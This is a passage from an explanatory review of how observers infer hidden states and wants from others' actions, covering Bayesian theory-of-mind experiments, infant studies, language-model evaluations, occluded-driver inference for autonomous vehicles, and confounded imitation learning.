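| Sees north and west, eats at west | 5 | A west with probability 0.8 |
| Sees north and west, heads east | 14 | A east with probability 0.57 |
| Sees north and west, eats at east | 8 | A east with probability 0.5 |
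| Sees north, west and east, eats at west | 3 | Three arrangements, equally likely |

Participants' answers followed a similar pattern. They were nearly unanimous about the second path and less certain about the last one, although it is longer. Their answers also changed little between the fourth path and the fifth, because they had already learned most of what they could from the searcher's decision to leave the west cart.

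### A plan for every world

Counting works only for a searcher who follows the rule perfectly. Baker and colleagues' model instead computes a plan for each of the 24 worlds and each belief the searcher might have started with. The plan specifies what he should do after anything he might see, weighing the value of a meal against the cost of each step. The model then applies Bayes' rule to the whole path:

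P(world | path) ∝ P(world) × Σ_b P(path | world, b) × P(b)

Here b is the searcher's initial belief about the carts, and Σ_b sums over all such beliefs. The probability of an arrangement is the sum of the probabilities of its four versions, with A and B each open or closed. The searcher is noisily rational, so a world in which he would have made a small mistake remains possible.

The effort of walking affects the inference. Suppose the path ends just after the searcher has left the north cart. Under the strict rule, 20 worlds remain possible, and B and C each have a 0.4 probability of being in the north. But both the model and the participants assigned C a higher probability than B. A hungry person who has found B open might settle for it if he doubts that A is open, but someone who has found only C has more to gain by walking on.

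The model treats all 24 worlds as equally likely, so A is closed half the time. Real food carts are probably closed less often at lunchtime, which would make the first worked path harder to interpret. Suppose A is closed only one day in twenty, and a searcher who sees C in the west gives up on A one time in twenty. If he returns to B, he is about as likely to have given up on A as to have found it closed.

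### How closely people matched the model

Baker and colleagues analyzed ratings from 176 people recruited online. Each person rated how likely each of the six arrangements was in 19 scenarios, including three introductory ones in which every cart was open. The table shows how well four models predicted the average ratings. The researchers repeatedly fitted each model to some of the scenarios and tested it on the others, so a model with more adjustable numbers had no automatic advantage.

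| Model | Correlation with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| Searcher already knows where everything is | 0.63 | 0.24 to 0.83 |
| Motion cues only | 0.61 | 0.10 to 0.83 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.46 | 0.17 to 0.79 |

A searcher who already knew where everything was would go straight to the best open cart, so under the second model a return to the north can only be a mistake. If walking takes no effort, a long detour doesn't suggest that the searcher hoped to find something better. The motion-cue model has 48 fitted weights and no representation of the searcher's mind. The weights capture, for example, how strongly people associate walking toward a spot with a preferred cart being there. This association is misleading when the searcher walks toward A, finds it closed and turns back.

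The full model clearly predicts people's answers best, but the intervals are too wide to rank the other three. The correlation also uses answers averaged over 176 people, so individuals may have reasoned less consistently. Baker and colleagues told participants how the searcher ranked the carts and when he would stop looking, but drivers are not given such information about other drivers.

In the model, the searcher looks around corners only because doing so may lead to a better meal, not because he has a separate goal of finding things out. Baker and colleagues point out that this motive is enough to predict some information-driven actions. For instance, if a wall had a window close to his starting point, the model would predict that he sometimes looks through it before walking around.

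### When the trucks are visible but the wants are not

In Experiment 1, participants could see where the food trucks were and had to infer the searcher's mental state. One scenario was the hungry student's detour past the Korean truck, described earlier. Participants rated how much he liked each truck and what he had initially believed was behind the building. They judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck there.

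Different combinations of wants and beliefs can explain the same action. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book badly enough to try. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may want to return it in the drop box.

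The next table shows the correlations for Experiment 1, from 73 scenarios and 16 participants.

| Model | Wants | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Searcher already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model that assumes the searcher is fully informed is fairly good at predicting what the searcher wants, because people usually walk toward what they want. It fails completely at predicting what the searcher believes, because someone who knows where everything is cannot expect a truck that isn't there.

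The motion-cue model predicts people's belief judgments about as well as the full model does, which weakens the case that people must reason about plans to judge what someone believes. Baker and colleagues reply that the cue model's predictions fall into two clusters and miss most of the variation within each. The cue model is also worse at predicting judgments about what someone wants and where the hidden carts are, and it needed a new set of weights for the carts.

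Beliefs may be harder to infer than wants because movements reveal them less directly. In an example from the 2011 paper, a woman reaching for a glass shows that she wants a drink, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it. That paper reports similar correlations, 0.90 for wants and 0.76 for beliefs, using only the 54 scenarios with a completed path. This is probably not an independent replication, because both papers describe 17 participants, 6 of them female, and report excluding one man who had not understood the instructions. The 2011 paper also tests a version in which the searcher's beliefs never change, whatever he sees. Its correlations were only 0.61 for wants and 0.39 for beliefs, so people evidently take into account what a searcher learns on the way.

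In one experiment, participants know what the searcher wants and infer where the carts are. In the other, they see where the trucks are and infer what he wants and believes. Neither experiment requires them to infer hidden locations and preferences together. Baker and colleagues mention such a case but don't test it. If the student walks behind the building and doesn't return, an observer who cannot see the far side can infer that there is a truck there and that he likes it better than the Korean one.

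### Choosing whom to watch

A later study, *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to combining the two unknowns. It analyzed data from 298 people across four versions of the treasure hunt described earlier, in which players watch a computer-controlled character to learn which wizard has an amulet. From the second version on, there were three treasure chests, and players didn't know which one the character was heading for. If the character walked past a wizard, that wizard might not have the amulet, or the character might not need it.

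Watching cost one point per step, moving cost three, and asking a wizard cost five. The researchers' model compares the cost of acting now with the expected cost of watching first:

cost of watching = Σ_i p_i × (steps of watching_i + cost of the remaining plan_i)

Each i is a possible combination of what the character wants and where the amulet is, and p_i is its probability. In an invented example, suppose the player would lose 40 points by acting now and loses one point for each step spent watching. If the character needs the amulet, four steps of watching will reveal the right wizard and leave a plan that loses 25 points, for a total of 29. If not, the player will watch for six steps, learn nothing useful and still lose the 40, for a total of 46. When both cases are equally likely, watching loses 37.5 points on average and is worthwhile. If the probability that the character needs the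 amulet is only 0.3, watching loses 40.9 points on average, so acting at once is better.

In the second version, the model's predictions of how long people would watch had a correlation of 0.91 with how long they actually watched. A model that ignored the character's goals reached 0.67, and one that considered goals but not costs reached 0.41. The researchers set the full model's parameters in advance instead of fitting them to people's behavior. But in all four versions, people watched longer than the model predicted, perhaps out of curiosity or caution.

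The fourth version included a novice who, like the player, didn't know which wizard had the amulet and tried the nearest one first. Players could not see whether the wizard handed it over, but they could infer this from whether the novice then walked to another wizard or headed for the treasure. On a map with few wizards, players preferred to watch a novice who was already close to one. When there were many wizards, one failed attempt ruled out little, and players preferred the expert. A novice can therefore be a better source than an expert if the observer can see how the novice reacts to what they find.

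These results suggest that people consider an agent's possible goals when they use its movements to find something. But Ying and colleagues compared the model's predictions with how long people watched, not with where they thought the amulet was or which chest they thought the character wanted. People could have watched for about as long as the model predicted and still drawn the wrong conclusion.

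### Surprise, delight and disgust

Baker and colleagues tested only adults, and it is unclear at what age children could solve the cart problem. Young children can learn about hidden objects from simpler evidence, such as a person's expression or tone of voice. *Emotion as Information in Early Social Learning*, a review of this research, argues that infants and children use such reactions to learn about hidden physical events as well as people's feelings.

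In one study from *"Yay! Yuck!" toddlers use others' emotional responses to reason about hidden objects* (Smith-Flores and Feigenson, 2022), an adult looked into a box and said either "Mmmm!" or "Awww!", and infants aged 12 to 17 months then reached in. Those who found a toy puppy kept searching longer if they had heard "Mmmm!", as if they thought the adult had been reacting to something else.

In Smith-Flores and Feigenson's first experiment, an adult looked into a box and said either "Yay! Yuck!" or something consistent, such as "Yay! Wow!" She then took out one object without letting the child see what it was. Children of about two searched the box for longer after the mixed reaction, which suggests that they thought something else was inside. They did not draw this conclusion when the conflicting reactions came from two adults. Two people may have different tastes, but one person is unlikely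 to be delighted and disgusted by the same object at once.

The toddlers therefore seem to allow for differences in taste when they infer what is in the box. But each experiment had only 16 children, so the lack of an effect with two adults is weaker evidence than the effect with one. Children of 20 months did not infer a second object from the mixed emotions, but they did when the adult used two made-up words, "A blick! A fep!"

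In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Wu, Merrick and Gweon (2024) studied how 156 infants aged 12 to 18 months responded to an adult's surprise. The adult appeared to draw a ball at random from a box in which 95 percent of the balls were one color. She put it in a container, peeked at it, and looked either surprised or mildly pleased before showing it to the infant. When she had not seemed surprised, the infants looked longer at a ball of the rare color than at one of the common color, as infants typically do with unlikely events. This difference disappeared or reversed when she had seemed surprised.

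Bayes' rule shows why surprise could have this effect. Suppose the adult looks surprised at 90 percent of white balls and 5 percent of red ones (these numbers are invented). Her surprise then raises the probability of a white ball from 0.05 to 0.49, so infants should find neither color much more surprising than the other. The infants probably weren't picking up some other cue from her, because she was only pretending to look and didn't know the color. But looking times measure infants' expectations only indirectly, and a surprised face may itself change how long they look.

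What an observer can infer from someone's surprise also depends on what that person already knew. In a study by Wu and Gweon, children aged three and four watched an experimenter discover one function of a new toy. Then either she or a newcomer played with the toy out of sight and expressed surprise. Children searched more widely for a hidden function when the experimenter was surprised. She already knew about the first function, so her surprise suggested there was another, whereas the newcomer might have been reacting to the first.

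These tasks are easier than finding the carts because a reaction follows directly from what the person has seen. In Blakey and colleagues' capsule task, children also had to consider a puppet's goal, and they succeeded only from about age six.

### Language models and the missing truck

Researchers have also tried versions of Experiment 1 on language models, which receive the locations of the food and have to infer what the searcher believes or wants. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) gave three models the original instructions and images for all 78 food-truck scenarios and compared their answers with the average human ratings. They also tested their own system, LIRAS, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash writes a formal description of the scene and the searcher, and a separate program does the Bayesian calculation.

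| System | Beliefs | Wants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| o3 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Misreading the images was only part of the problem, because Gemini's correlations were still just 0.03 and 0.19 when it received the formal description that LIRAS had built but had to answer without the separate program. The gap between o3 and LIRAS was smaller on other tasks. In five versions of a game with keys and gems, o3's correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 and those of LIRAS from 0.74 to 0.79. Much stronger models have since replaced all three models, so these scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

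*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) presents the task as text. A person starts near a Chinese restaurant, walks until they can see that a Japanese restaurant is closed, and returns to eat Chinese food without trying the open Mexican restaurant. The best explanation is that they prefer Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. This was one of 20 hypotheses, so an even split would give it a probability of 5 percent. GPT-4o gave it 1.2 percent when asked directly and 11.9 percent with a prompt that guided it through the steps. When GPT-4o estimated how likely each action was under each hypothesis, and ordinary code applied Bayes' rule, the figure rose to 48.4 percent.

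Two other prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion, made GPT-4o more confident that the person preferred Chinese food. GPT-4o treated the final choice as a sign of preference and ignored what the person had discovered on the way.

The same mistake appeared in a more open-ended test, in which Carol tries to learn what her coworker Alice likes to eat. Alice likes Thai and Indian food, among other things, but in three of four scenes she eats something else because she is ill or has limited options. When asked directly, GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.62 to hypotheses that she prefers plain or comfort food and 0.05 to Thai or Indian. The version that calculated how likely each choice was under the circumstances gave 0.37 to Thai or Indian. This is only one invented story, but it shows how an observer can mistake a reaction to circumstances for a preference.

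## When the observer knows neither the hidden state nor what the driver wants

An observer who sees a driver brake can mistake a reaction to circumstances for a preference, as GPT-4o did with Alice's lunches. The observer can also make the opposite mistake and take a habit of braking as a sign that somebody is crossing. The driving methods described so far mostly avoid this problem by assuming that what the driver wants is known. An observer who knows neither what the driver wants nor the state of the road needs *joint inference*, which estimates both together because what the action reveals about one depends on the other.

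### One press of the brake, two unknowns

Let s be the hidden state and a the action, as before, and let w stand for what the driver wants. Bayes' rule becomes:

P(s, w | a) ∝ P(a | s, w) P(s) P(w)

The observer does the same calculation as before, but over every combination of hidden state and what the driver might want. Multiplying P(s) by P(w) assumes that the two are unrelated before the driver acts. That would be wrong if, for instance, nervous drivers avoided busy streets.

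Suppose a pedestrian is on the hidden part of the crosswalk one time in ten, and one driver in five is cautious. An ordinary driver brakes with probability 0.9 if there is a pedestrian and 0.05 if the road is clear. For a cautious driver, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.8. All these numbers are invented.

| Combination | Prior | Chance of braking | Product | Probability after braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
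| Pedestrian, ordinary driver | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.27 |
| Clear road, ordinary driver | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.13 |
| Pedestrian, cautious driver | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 | 0.07 |
| Clear road, cautious driver | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.144 | 0.53 |

Adding up the rows gives a probability of 0.34 that a pedestrian is there and 0.60 that the driver is cautious. Both have roughly tripled. The most likely single explanation is a cautious driver at an empty crosswalk, but it is only slightly more likely than not.

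An observer who assumes that every driver is ordinary uses only the first two rows and puts the probability of a pedestrian at 0.67, twice what it should be. An observer behind the other car who sees no pedestrian in the crosswalk, and concludes that there is none, uses only the clear-road rows. That puts the probability of a pedestrian at zero and the probability that the driver is cautious at 0.80 instead of 0.60.

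If a pedestrian then steps out from behind the car, the probability that the driver is cautious falls to 0.21, almost where it began. Both kinds of driver nearly always brake for a pedestrian, so the braking is now only weak evidence of which kind this driver is. Statisticians call this explaining away. If the observer instead learned that the driver is cautious, the probability of a pedestrian would fall from 0.34 to 0.12.

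Mistaking a reaction for a habit also distorts later inferences. Suppose a pedestrian crossed but the observer never saw them. When the same driver brakes at the next such crosswalk, an observer who assigns a probability of 0.80 to the driver being cautious raises the probability of a pedestrian only to 0.14. An observer who had seen the first pedestrian would raise it to 0.33. Joint inference gives 0.17, hardly better than 0.14, because the observer can't tell which explanation is right after seeing the driver brake once. But joint inference still allows for a pedestrian at the first crosswalk, so later evidence can change the estimate of the driver.

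*Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hanna, Rahman and colleagues, Five AI, 2021) applies joint inference to traffic. In its example, the ego vehicle is trying to merge, and a car on the main road has stopped and left a gap. The driver may be letting the ego vehicle in. Or the driver may be waiting to turn, without having signaled, until an oncoming car passes that a building hides from the ego vehicle. In that second case, pulling into the gap could cause a collision.

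The driver's wants are a destination here, not a degree of caution. For each destination g and each possible arrangement z of hidden vehicles, the method compares two costs:

L = exp(β (c* − c⁺))

Here c* is the cost of the best route to g, and c⁺ is the cost of what the driver has done so far plus the best way to finish. β sets how closely drivers are assumed to follow the best plan. Suppose β is 1 and the stop has cost the driver 3 units. If the driver wants to turn and a hidden car is coming, stopping was the best plan and L is 1. In every other case the stop was a waste and L is about 0.05. With invented priors of 0.3 for turning and 0.2 for a hidden car, joint inference raises these probabilities to 0.67 and 0.63. Inference over destinations alone would leave turning at 0.3, because stopping on an empty road is equally wasteful whether the driver is turning or going straight.

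Hanna and colleagues point out that inferring goals with one method and hidden vehicles with another, then multiplying the results, does not give the joint probability. In the crosswalk example, multiplying 0.34 by 0.60 gives 0.20 for a pedestrian and a cautious driver together, nearly three times the correct 0.07.

In simulation, their method produced more accurate beliefs than one that inferred only goals, and it drove safely through several scenes in which other planners collided. Those scenes were chosen because hidden vehicles made goals hard to recognize, so the results don't show how often this matters in ordinary traffic. The method needs two plans for every combination of destination and arrangement of hidden vehicles. With four destinations and five possible hidden vehicles, each present or absent, that makes 256 plans for each visible car. Because the cost function is fixed in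 advance, the method cannot infer that a driver is simply cautious.

### What repetition can settle

One press of the brake is weak evidence, but the observer may see the same driver many times. With pedestrians at one approach in ten, an ordinary driver brakes on 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135 of approaches and a cautious one on 0.815. These rates are so far apart that the observer can tell the two types of driver apart after a few approaches. If the driver brakes on three out of four, the probability that the driver is cautious is 0.92, even if the observer never sees the crosswalk.

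This works only because the observer knows how often pedestrians cross. On a street where a pedestrian is there nine times in ten, an ordinary driver brakes on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815 of approaches, the same rate as a cautious driver on the quiet street. Suppose one street in twenty is that busy. The prior probability is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 for a cautious driver on a quiet street and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for an ordinary driver on a busy one, a ratio of 4.75 to 1. Each observation is equally likely under both explanations, as with the slow drivers on the bend, so the ratio is still 4.75 to 1 after a thousand approaches.

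Economists call this an identification problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods from economics and machine learning for inferring preferences from choices, and show that behavior alone is not enough to determine both preferences and beliefs. They compare the number of unknowns with the number of values that can be learned from behavior. With two states and two actions, the unknowns are one number for how much the agent values the future, two for rewards and eight for beliefs about what follows from each action. Perfect knowledge of the agent's behavior supplies two numbers, the rate of braking in each state. An observer who cannot see the state gets only the overall rate.

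*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) concludes that, in general, nothing useful can be inferred from behavior without some assumption about how the agent plans. The assumption can allow for an imperfect agent. The paper's framework lets the researcher fix some parts of the model and estimate others, such as how biased the agent's beliefs are.

Sometimes the observer can safely assume what the agent wants. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players that assumes servers want to win the game. Researchers can then use a player's choice of where to serve to infer what the player believes about the chances of winning with each serve direction. Drivers are harder to interpret because they want several things and weigh them differently.

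*Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) tests whether language models can work out if another road user will go first or give way, based on a description of the traffic every half second. Kumar first tried to make the test harder by adding random noise to the other car's movements. This did not change DeepSeek's score, which Kumar attributes to models averaging out the noise over several turns. It was more effective to make both kinds of driver behave identically until the ego vehicle came close. Before that point, the observations contain no information about the driver's intention, so remembering more of them does not help.

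Learning from repeated observations also assumes that the driver stays the same. Someone new to a street may brake at every crosswalk until they learn which ones are usually empty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. It proves that the observer can recover the preferences of some kinds of learner, and shows that no such guarantee is possible for others.

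### Slowing because the driver cannot see either

Both explanations so far assume that the braking driver can see the crosswalk. The driver may instead be slowing because their view is blocked too. In *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023) simulated a driver passing a large parked vehicle that might hide a pedestrian, though none of the runs included one.

The simulated driver chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*, a quantity that falls when a plan is likely to lead to outcomes the driver prefers and also when it is likely to resolve the driver's uncertainty:

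expected free energy = − (value of preferred outcomes) − (value of information)

The value of information is how much the driver expects their beliefs to change after seeing what the plan will reveal. The driver starts at the speed limit of 10 meters per second and believes there is a 20 percent chance that a pedestrian is behind an obstruction. When the car can only go straight, it slows, the driver can see behind the obstruction after about three seconds, and the car speeds up again. When the car can also move sideways, it slows and drifts left, and the driver sees behind the obstruction about a second sooner. If the driver falsely believes that nobody could be there, the car neither slows nor drifts.

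A driver can slow down without seeking information. Engström and colleagues attribute the slowing in the first run entirely to the driver's preferences for avoiding a collision and for not braking hard, since driving forward would have opened the view anyway. The drift to the left is an information-driven action in the stronger sense, because the driver briefly leaves the middle of the lane, where they prefer to be, to get an earlier view.

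Now suppose, in the crosswalk example, that the driver's view is blocked half the time. When it is blocked, an ordinary driver brakes with probability 0.7 and a cautious one with probability 0.9, whether or not a pedestrian is on the crosswalk (these numbers are also invented). Seeing the driver brake once now raises the probability of a pedestrian to only 0.16, instead of 0.34, and the probability that the driver is cautious to only 0.34, instead of 0.60. The most likely explanation, with probability 0.73, is that the driver could not see.

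The driver's next actions may help show why the driver slowed. A driver who slowed only because the view was blocked should speed up after seeing that the road is empty, whereas one who is yielding should keep braking. A drift toward the middle of the road is more ambiguous, because the driver may be trying to see past the parked vehicle or already steering around somebody.

Engström and colleagues show single simulated runs, so it is uncertain how closely real drivers follow this pattern. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) compares a later version of the model with data on how people respond to a suddenly braking car, an oncoming car crossing into their lane, and a car failing to yield. The model reproduced the timing and choice of maneuvers well, including in the third situation, which the researchers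 had not used to set its parameters. But drivers in these emergencies can do little to reduce their uncertainty, so the comparison does not test whether people drift sideways to get a better view.

### False beliefs and temptations

The simulated driver who is wrongly sure that nobody is there behaves exactly like one who doesn't care about pedestrians. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that can tell such cases apart when the evidence allows, and otherwise keeps several explanations. Their observer sees the whole map but doesn't know what the agent believes about it, what the agent wants, or whether it gives in to temptation.

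The model represents temptation by dividing a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the discounting. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts as only $55, so the agent prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives. The model then applies Bayes' rule to every combination of beliefs, preferences, discounting and noise.

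In one of their scenes, the agent takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe. The shorter route passes a donut shop, so the agent may be avoiding temptation. But the long route passes a closed noodle shop, so the agent may instead have wanted noodles, not known that the shop was closed, and settled for the cafe. The model links what the agent wanted to what it believed. The path suggests a strong liking for noodles if the agent was confident that the noodle shop was open, but is no evidence about noodles if the agent knew it was closed.

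Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this path in their own words. Another 31 people explained a path that headed toward the cafe but ended at a donut shop, even though a nearer branch of the shop had been open all along. For both paths, the model's top three explanations were the same as people's, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both.

A separate group of 120 people gave a different ranking, with temptation, or the avoidance of it, rated highest. These people knew that the agent had accurate beliefs, and they had also seen it make two earlier trips that suggested it preferred the cafe. Observers therefore seem to explain the same path differently depending on what they know about the agent's knowledge, though the earlier trips may account for part of the difference.

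In a third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose donuts twice and the vegetarian cafe once. The model treated the nearby donuts as temptations and gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A version without temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Among the participants, 54 percent (plus or minus 7 points) thought the agent preferred the cafe, so they may have been evenly split. All three experiments compare the model with human opinion, but people could also be wrong about the agent. Evans and colleagues list a better standard of comparison as one priority for further work.

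### Three learners watching the same driver

The difference between these ways of interpreting behavior matters most when the observer uses them to learn to drive. Suppose three learners watch an ordinary driver on the busy street, where pedestrians are present nine times in ten. Parked vans hide the crosswalk from the learners but not from the driver. One learner copies the driver's actions, one infers only what the driver wants, and one infers both that and the hidden state.

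The copier learns to brake on 81.5 percent of approaches to a crosswalk that looks empty, and it will brake just as often on an open street with nobody in sight. Copying a driver on the quiet street would be more dangerous. In 1,000 approaches there with 100 pedestrians, the driver brakes 135 times, 90 of them for a pedestrian. A copier that cannot see the pedestrians also brakes 135 times, but at random, so it stops for only about 14 of the 100 pedestrians.

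The copier's own actions can then mislead it further. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A program trained on recordings of the expert learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the program has to choose for itself, it picks at random and then becomes certain that it picked correctly, although the true probability is still one half.

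The expert's choice was evidence about the boxes because the expert knew what was in them. The program's choice is not, because the program did not know. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the program's own action as an *intervention*, written do(a), which removes one term from Bayes' rule. With o for the outcome of the action:

- expert's action: P(s | a, o) ∝ P(s) P(a | s) P(o | s, a)
- program's own action: P(s | do(a), o) ∝ P(s) P(o | s, a)

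The program can still learn from what happens after it acts, but not from the fact that it acted. A copier that brakes at random on the quiet street should leave the probability of a pedestrian at 0.1. If it interprets its own braking like an ordinary driver's, it will raise the probability to 0.67.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If a program tries machine 3 and wins nothing, the correct calculation lowers the probability that machine 3 is the best from 0.20 to 0.08. A program that treats its own choice as the expert's raises it to 0.33 despite the loss. In two of three 20-round runs, the program that made this mistake settled mostly on a wrong machine. The program that used the correct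 formula ended up playing mainly the best machine in all three.

More recordings of the expert do not solve this problem, because the expert's actions in each one depend on something hidden from the learner. Ortega and colleagues propose that the learner act and the expert then say what they would have done in the same situation, which requires an expert who is available during training. They add that the problem becomes small when the learner can tell from its observations what the expert knew.

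Later work describes the expert's extra knowledge as a *confounder*, a hidden common cause that makes two things correlate although neither causes the other. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the example of a body whose orientation the expert can sense but the learner cannot. A compass reading depends on the orientation and on the wind. The reading correlates with the expert's movements but has no effect on them or on what happens next, so a learner that relies on it can make mistakes when the wind changes.

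*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms that aim to perform at least as well as the expert despite such hidden causes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates hidden factors that the expert can see from those that only add noise to the expert's actions. A learner can infer something about the factors the expert sees from the history of the recording, and the later part of a recording can explain the earlier part. For example, a driver who stops for four seconds and then moves off was probably waiting for somebody to cross.

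The learner that infers only what the driver wants makes a different mistake. It assumes the crosswalk is empty, observes the driver braking on 81.5 percent of approaches, and becomes practically certain that the driver is cautious. If it adopts those wants, it will brake at 80 percent of the empty crosswalks it meets. Unlike the copier, it can work out how to respond to a pedestrian in plain view, since a cautious driver brakes for one 95 percent of the time.

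The learner that infers both the hidden state and what the driver wants will identify the driver as ordinary if it knows that the street is busy. Otherwise, it wrongly favors a cautious driver on a quiet street, but only by 4.75 to 1. If it then glimpses behind the vans twice while the driver is braking and sees a pedestrian each time, the ratio becomes about 15 to 1 in favor of an ordinary driver on a busy street. The same glimpses would not change the conclusion of the learner that infers only what the driver wants, because it counts hundreds of earlier brakings as reactions to nothing.

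In *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) note that a learner who knows the true reward function but sees less than the expert may need to act differently from the expert. With the penalties used earlier, 100 for driving on toward a pedestrian and 5 for slowing, a car that cannot see the quiet crosswalk should slow every time, although the driver who can see it brakes on only 13.5 percent of approaches. Scoring the car by how closely it matches the driver would therefore count its correct behavior as error. Djeumou and colleagues give the learner some of the missing information as formal rules about the task, such as reaching a destination without leaving the road.

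### Ways to reduce the ambiguity

For driving, the easiest remedy is probably to record what the other driver could see. A map of the scene and the vehicles' positions show whether the driver had a clear line of sight. In the example with three explanations, knowing that the view was clear restores the original probabilities of 0.34 for a pedestrian and 0.60 for caution. Knowing that it was blocked leaves the pedestrian at 0.1 and caution at 0.24, so the observer can ignore the braking almost entirely. But the line of sight does not show whether the driver was looking or what the driver expected to find. In Engström and colleagues' simulations, the expectation alone determined whether the car slowed.

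When researchers collect the demonstrations themselves, they can control what the demonstrator sees. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people play maze games with everything hidden except their character's immediate surroundings, and steer a robot arm to insert a peg while the shape of the hole was masked. Programs that learned from these people did better on new tasks than programs that learned from people with a full view. The researchers also prove an error bound in which the part due to new tasks grows with √(I/m), where I is how much information the demonstrator has about the task and m is the number of tasks. Cutting I to a quarter therefore halves this part of the bound, as would quadrupling m.

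Their programs received the full view that the demonstrators lacked, so the experiment does not directly test a learner that sees less than its teacher. It does suggest why a less informed teacher can be useful. A demonstrator who does not know the way has to look for it, which shows the learner how to search rather than just one route. Similarly, a car that often has a blocked view may learn more about approaching a crosswalk from drivers whose view was also blocked. Researchers cannot hide pedestrians from real drivers, but they could select recordings in which parked vehicles blocked the driver's view.

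Another remedy is to check the hidden state afterwards. A car that passes the crosswalk a second later can usually see whether anybody was there, and it can then correct the probability that the driver is cautious to 0.21 if somebody was or 0.80 if nobody was. The check has to allow for pedestrians who have already left. If half of them were gone before the car could see the crosswalk, an empty crosswalk would raise the probability of caution only to 0.68. A car that assumed every crosswalk it found empty had been empty all along would gradually come to classify ordinary drivers as cautious. A check can also come too late for the current decision, though it improves the next one.

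Watching one driver on several streets helps because the driver's preferences stay the same while the pedestrians change. If the driver also brakes at the high rate on a second street, an incautious driver explains the braking only if both streets are busy. The ratio in favor of a cautious driver then rises from 4.75 to 1 to about 90 to 1. But this assumes that whether one street is busy is independent of whether the other is. Someone who delivers parcels to shops may spend all day on busy streets, and would look cautious on every one.

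Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments can be enough to determine an agent's rewards, up to a constant, if they work in sufficiently different ways. But the observer must know how each environment works, and that knowledge is missing when both crosswalks are hidden. They also describe how a self-driving car that learns rewards only from city driving may mistake features of city traffic for things drivers want, and then drive badly in the countryside. An observer can also compare many drivers at one crosswalk, but this can mislead if the drivers copy one another.

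When none of this is possible in time, the ego vehicle can leave both explanations open and choose an action that suits both. Suppose driving on carries a penalty of 100 if a pedestrian is there, and stopping completely carries a penalty of 20 either way. Creeping forward until the crosswalk is visible carries a penalty of 5, plus the 20 for stopping if someone is there. After the other driver brakes, the probability of a pedestrian is 0.34, so the expected penalty is 34 for driving on, 20 for stopping, and 5 + 0.34 × 20, or about 12, for creeping forward. Creeping forward is therefore the best choice, but an observer who had decided that the driver was merely cautious would drive on.

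Hanna and colleagues' planner considers several explanations by simulating many possible futures. For each future, it draws a destination and an arrangement of hidden vehicles according to their probabilities. The plan that does best across these futures allows for both a courteous driver and one who is waiting for a hidden car. But each simulation treats the drawn destination and arrangement as known, so such a planner may undervalue creeping forward to find out which explanation is right.

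Kumar's driving test rewards this kind of patience. A driver who always goes collides with cars that don't give way, and one who always stops never gets through. A short set of hand-written rules does well by edging forward and waiting until the other car is clearly either going or yielding. In the hardest version, another driver who intends to go first brakes gently, as if yielding, then speeds up when the ego vehicle starts to move. Of the six language models Kumar tested, the best succeeded in 68 percent of episodes on average across three kinds of encounter. Developers have released stronger models since that test in June 2026. The test also covers only half of the problem, because the other road user's intention is hidden but no one is out of sight behind a van.

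## When people infer the world from each other's choices

In most of the cases so far, one person reacts to the world and another watches, but in economic life people usually do both. Someone looking for dinner sees which restaurants others have chosen, then makes a choice that the next passer-by sees. Economists call this *social learning*. They have shown that a long line of such people can get stuck on the wrong restaurant, even when each person has some information of their own, everyone reasons perfectly, and everyone wants the same thing.

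Two papers from 1992 started this research: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

### How a cascade starts

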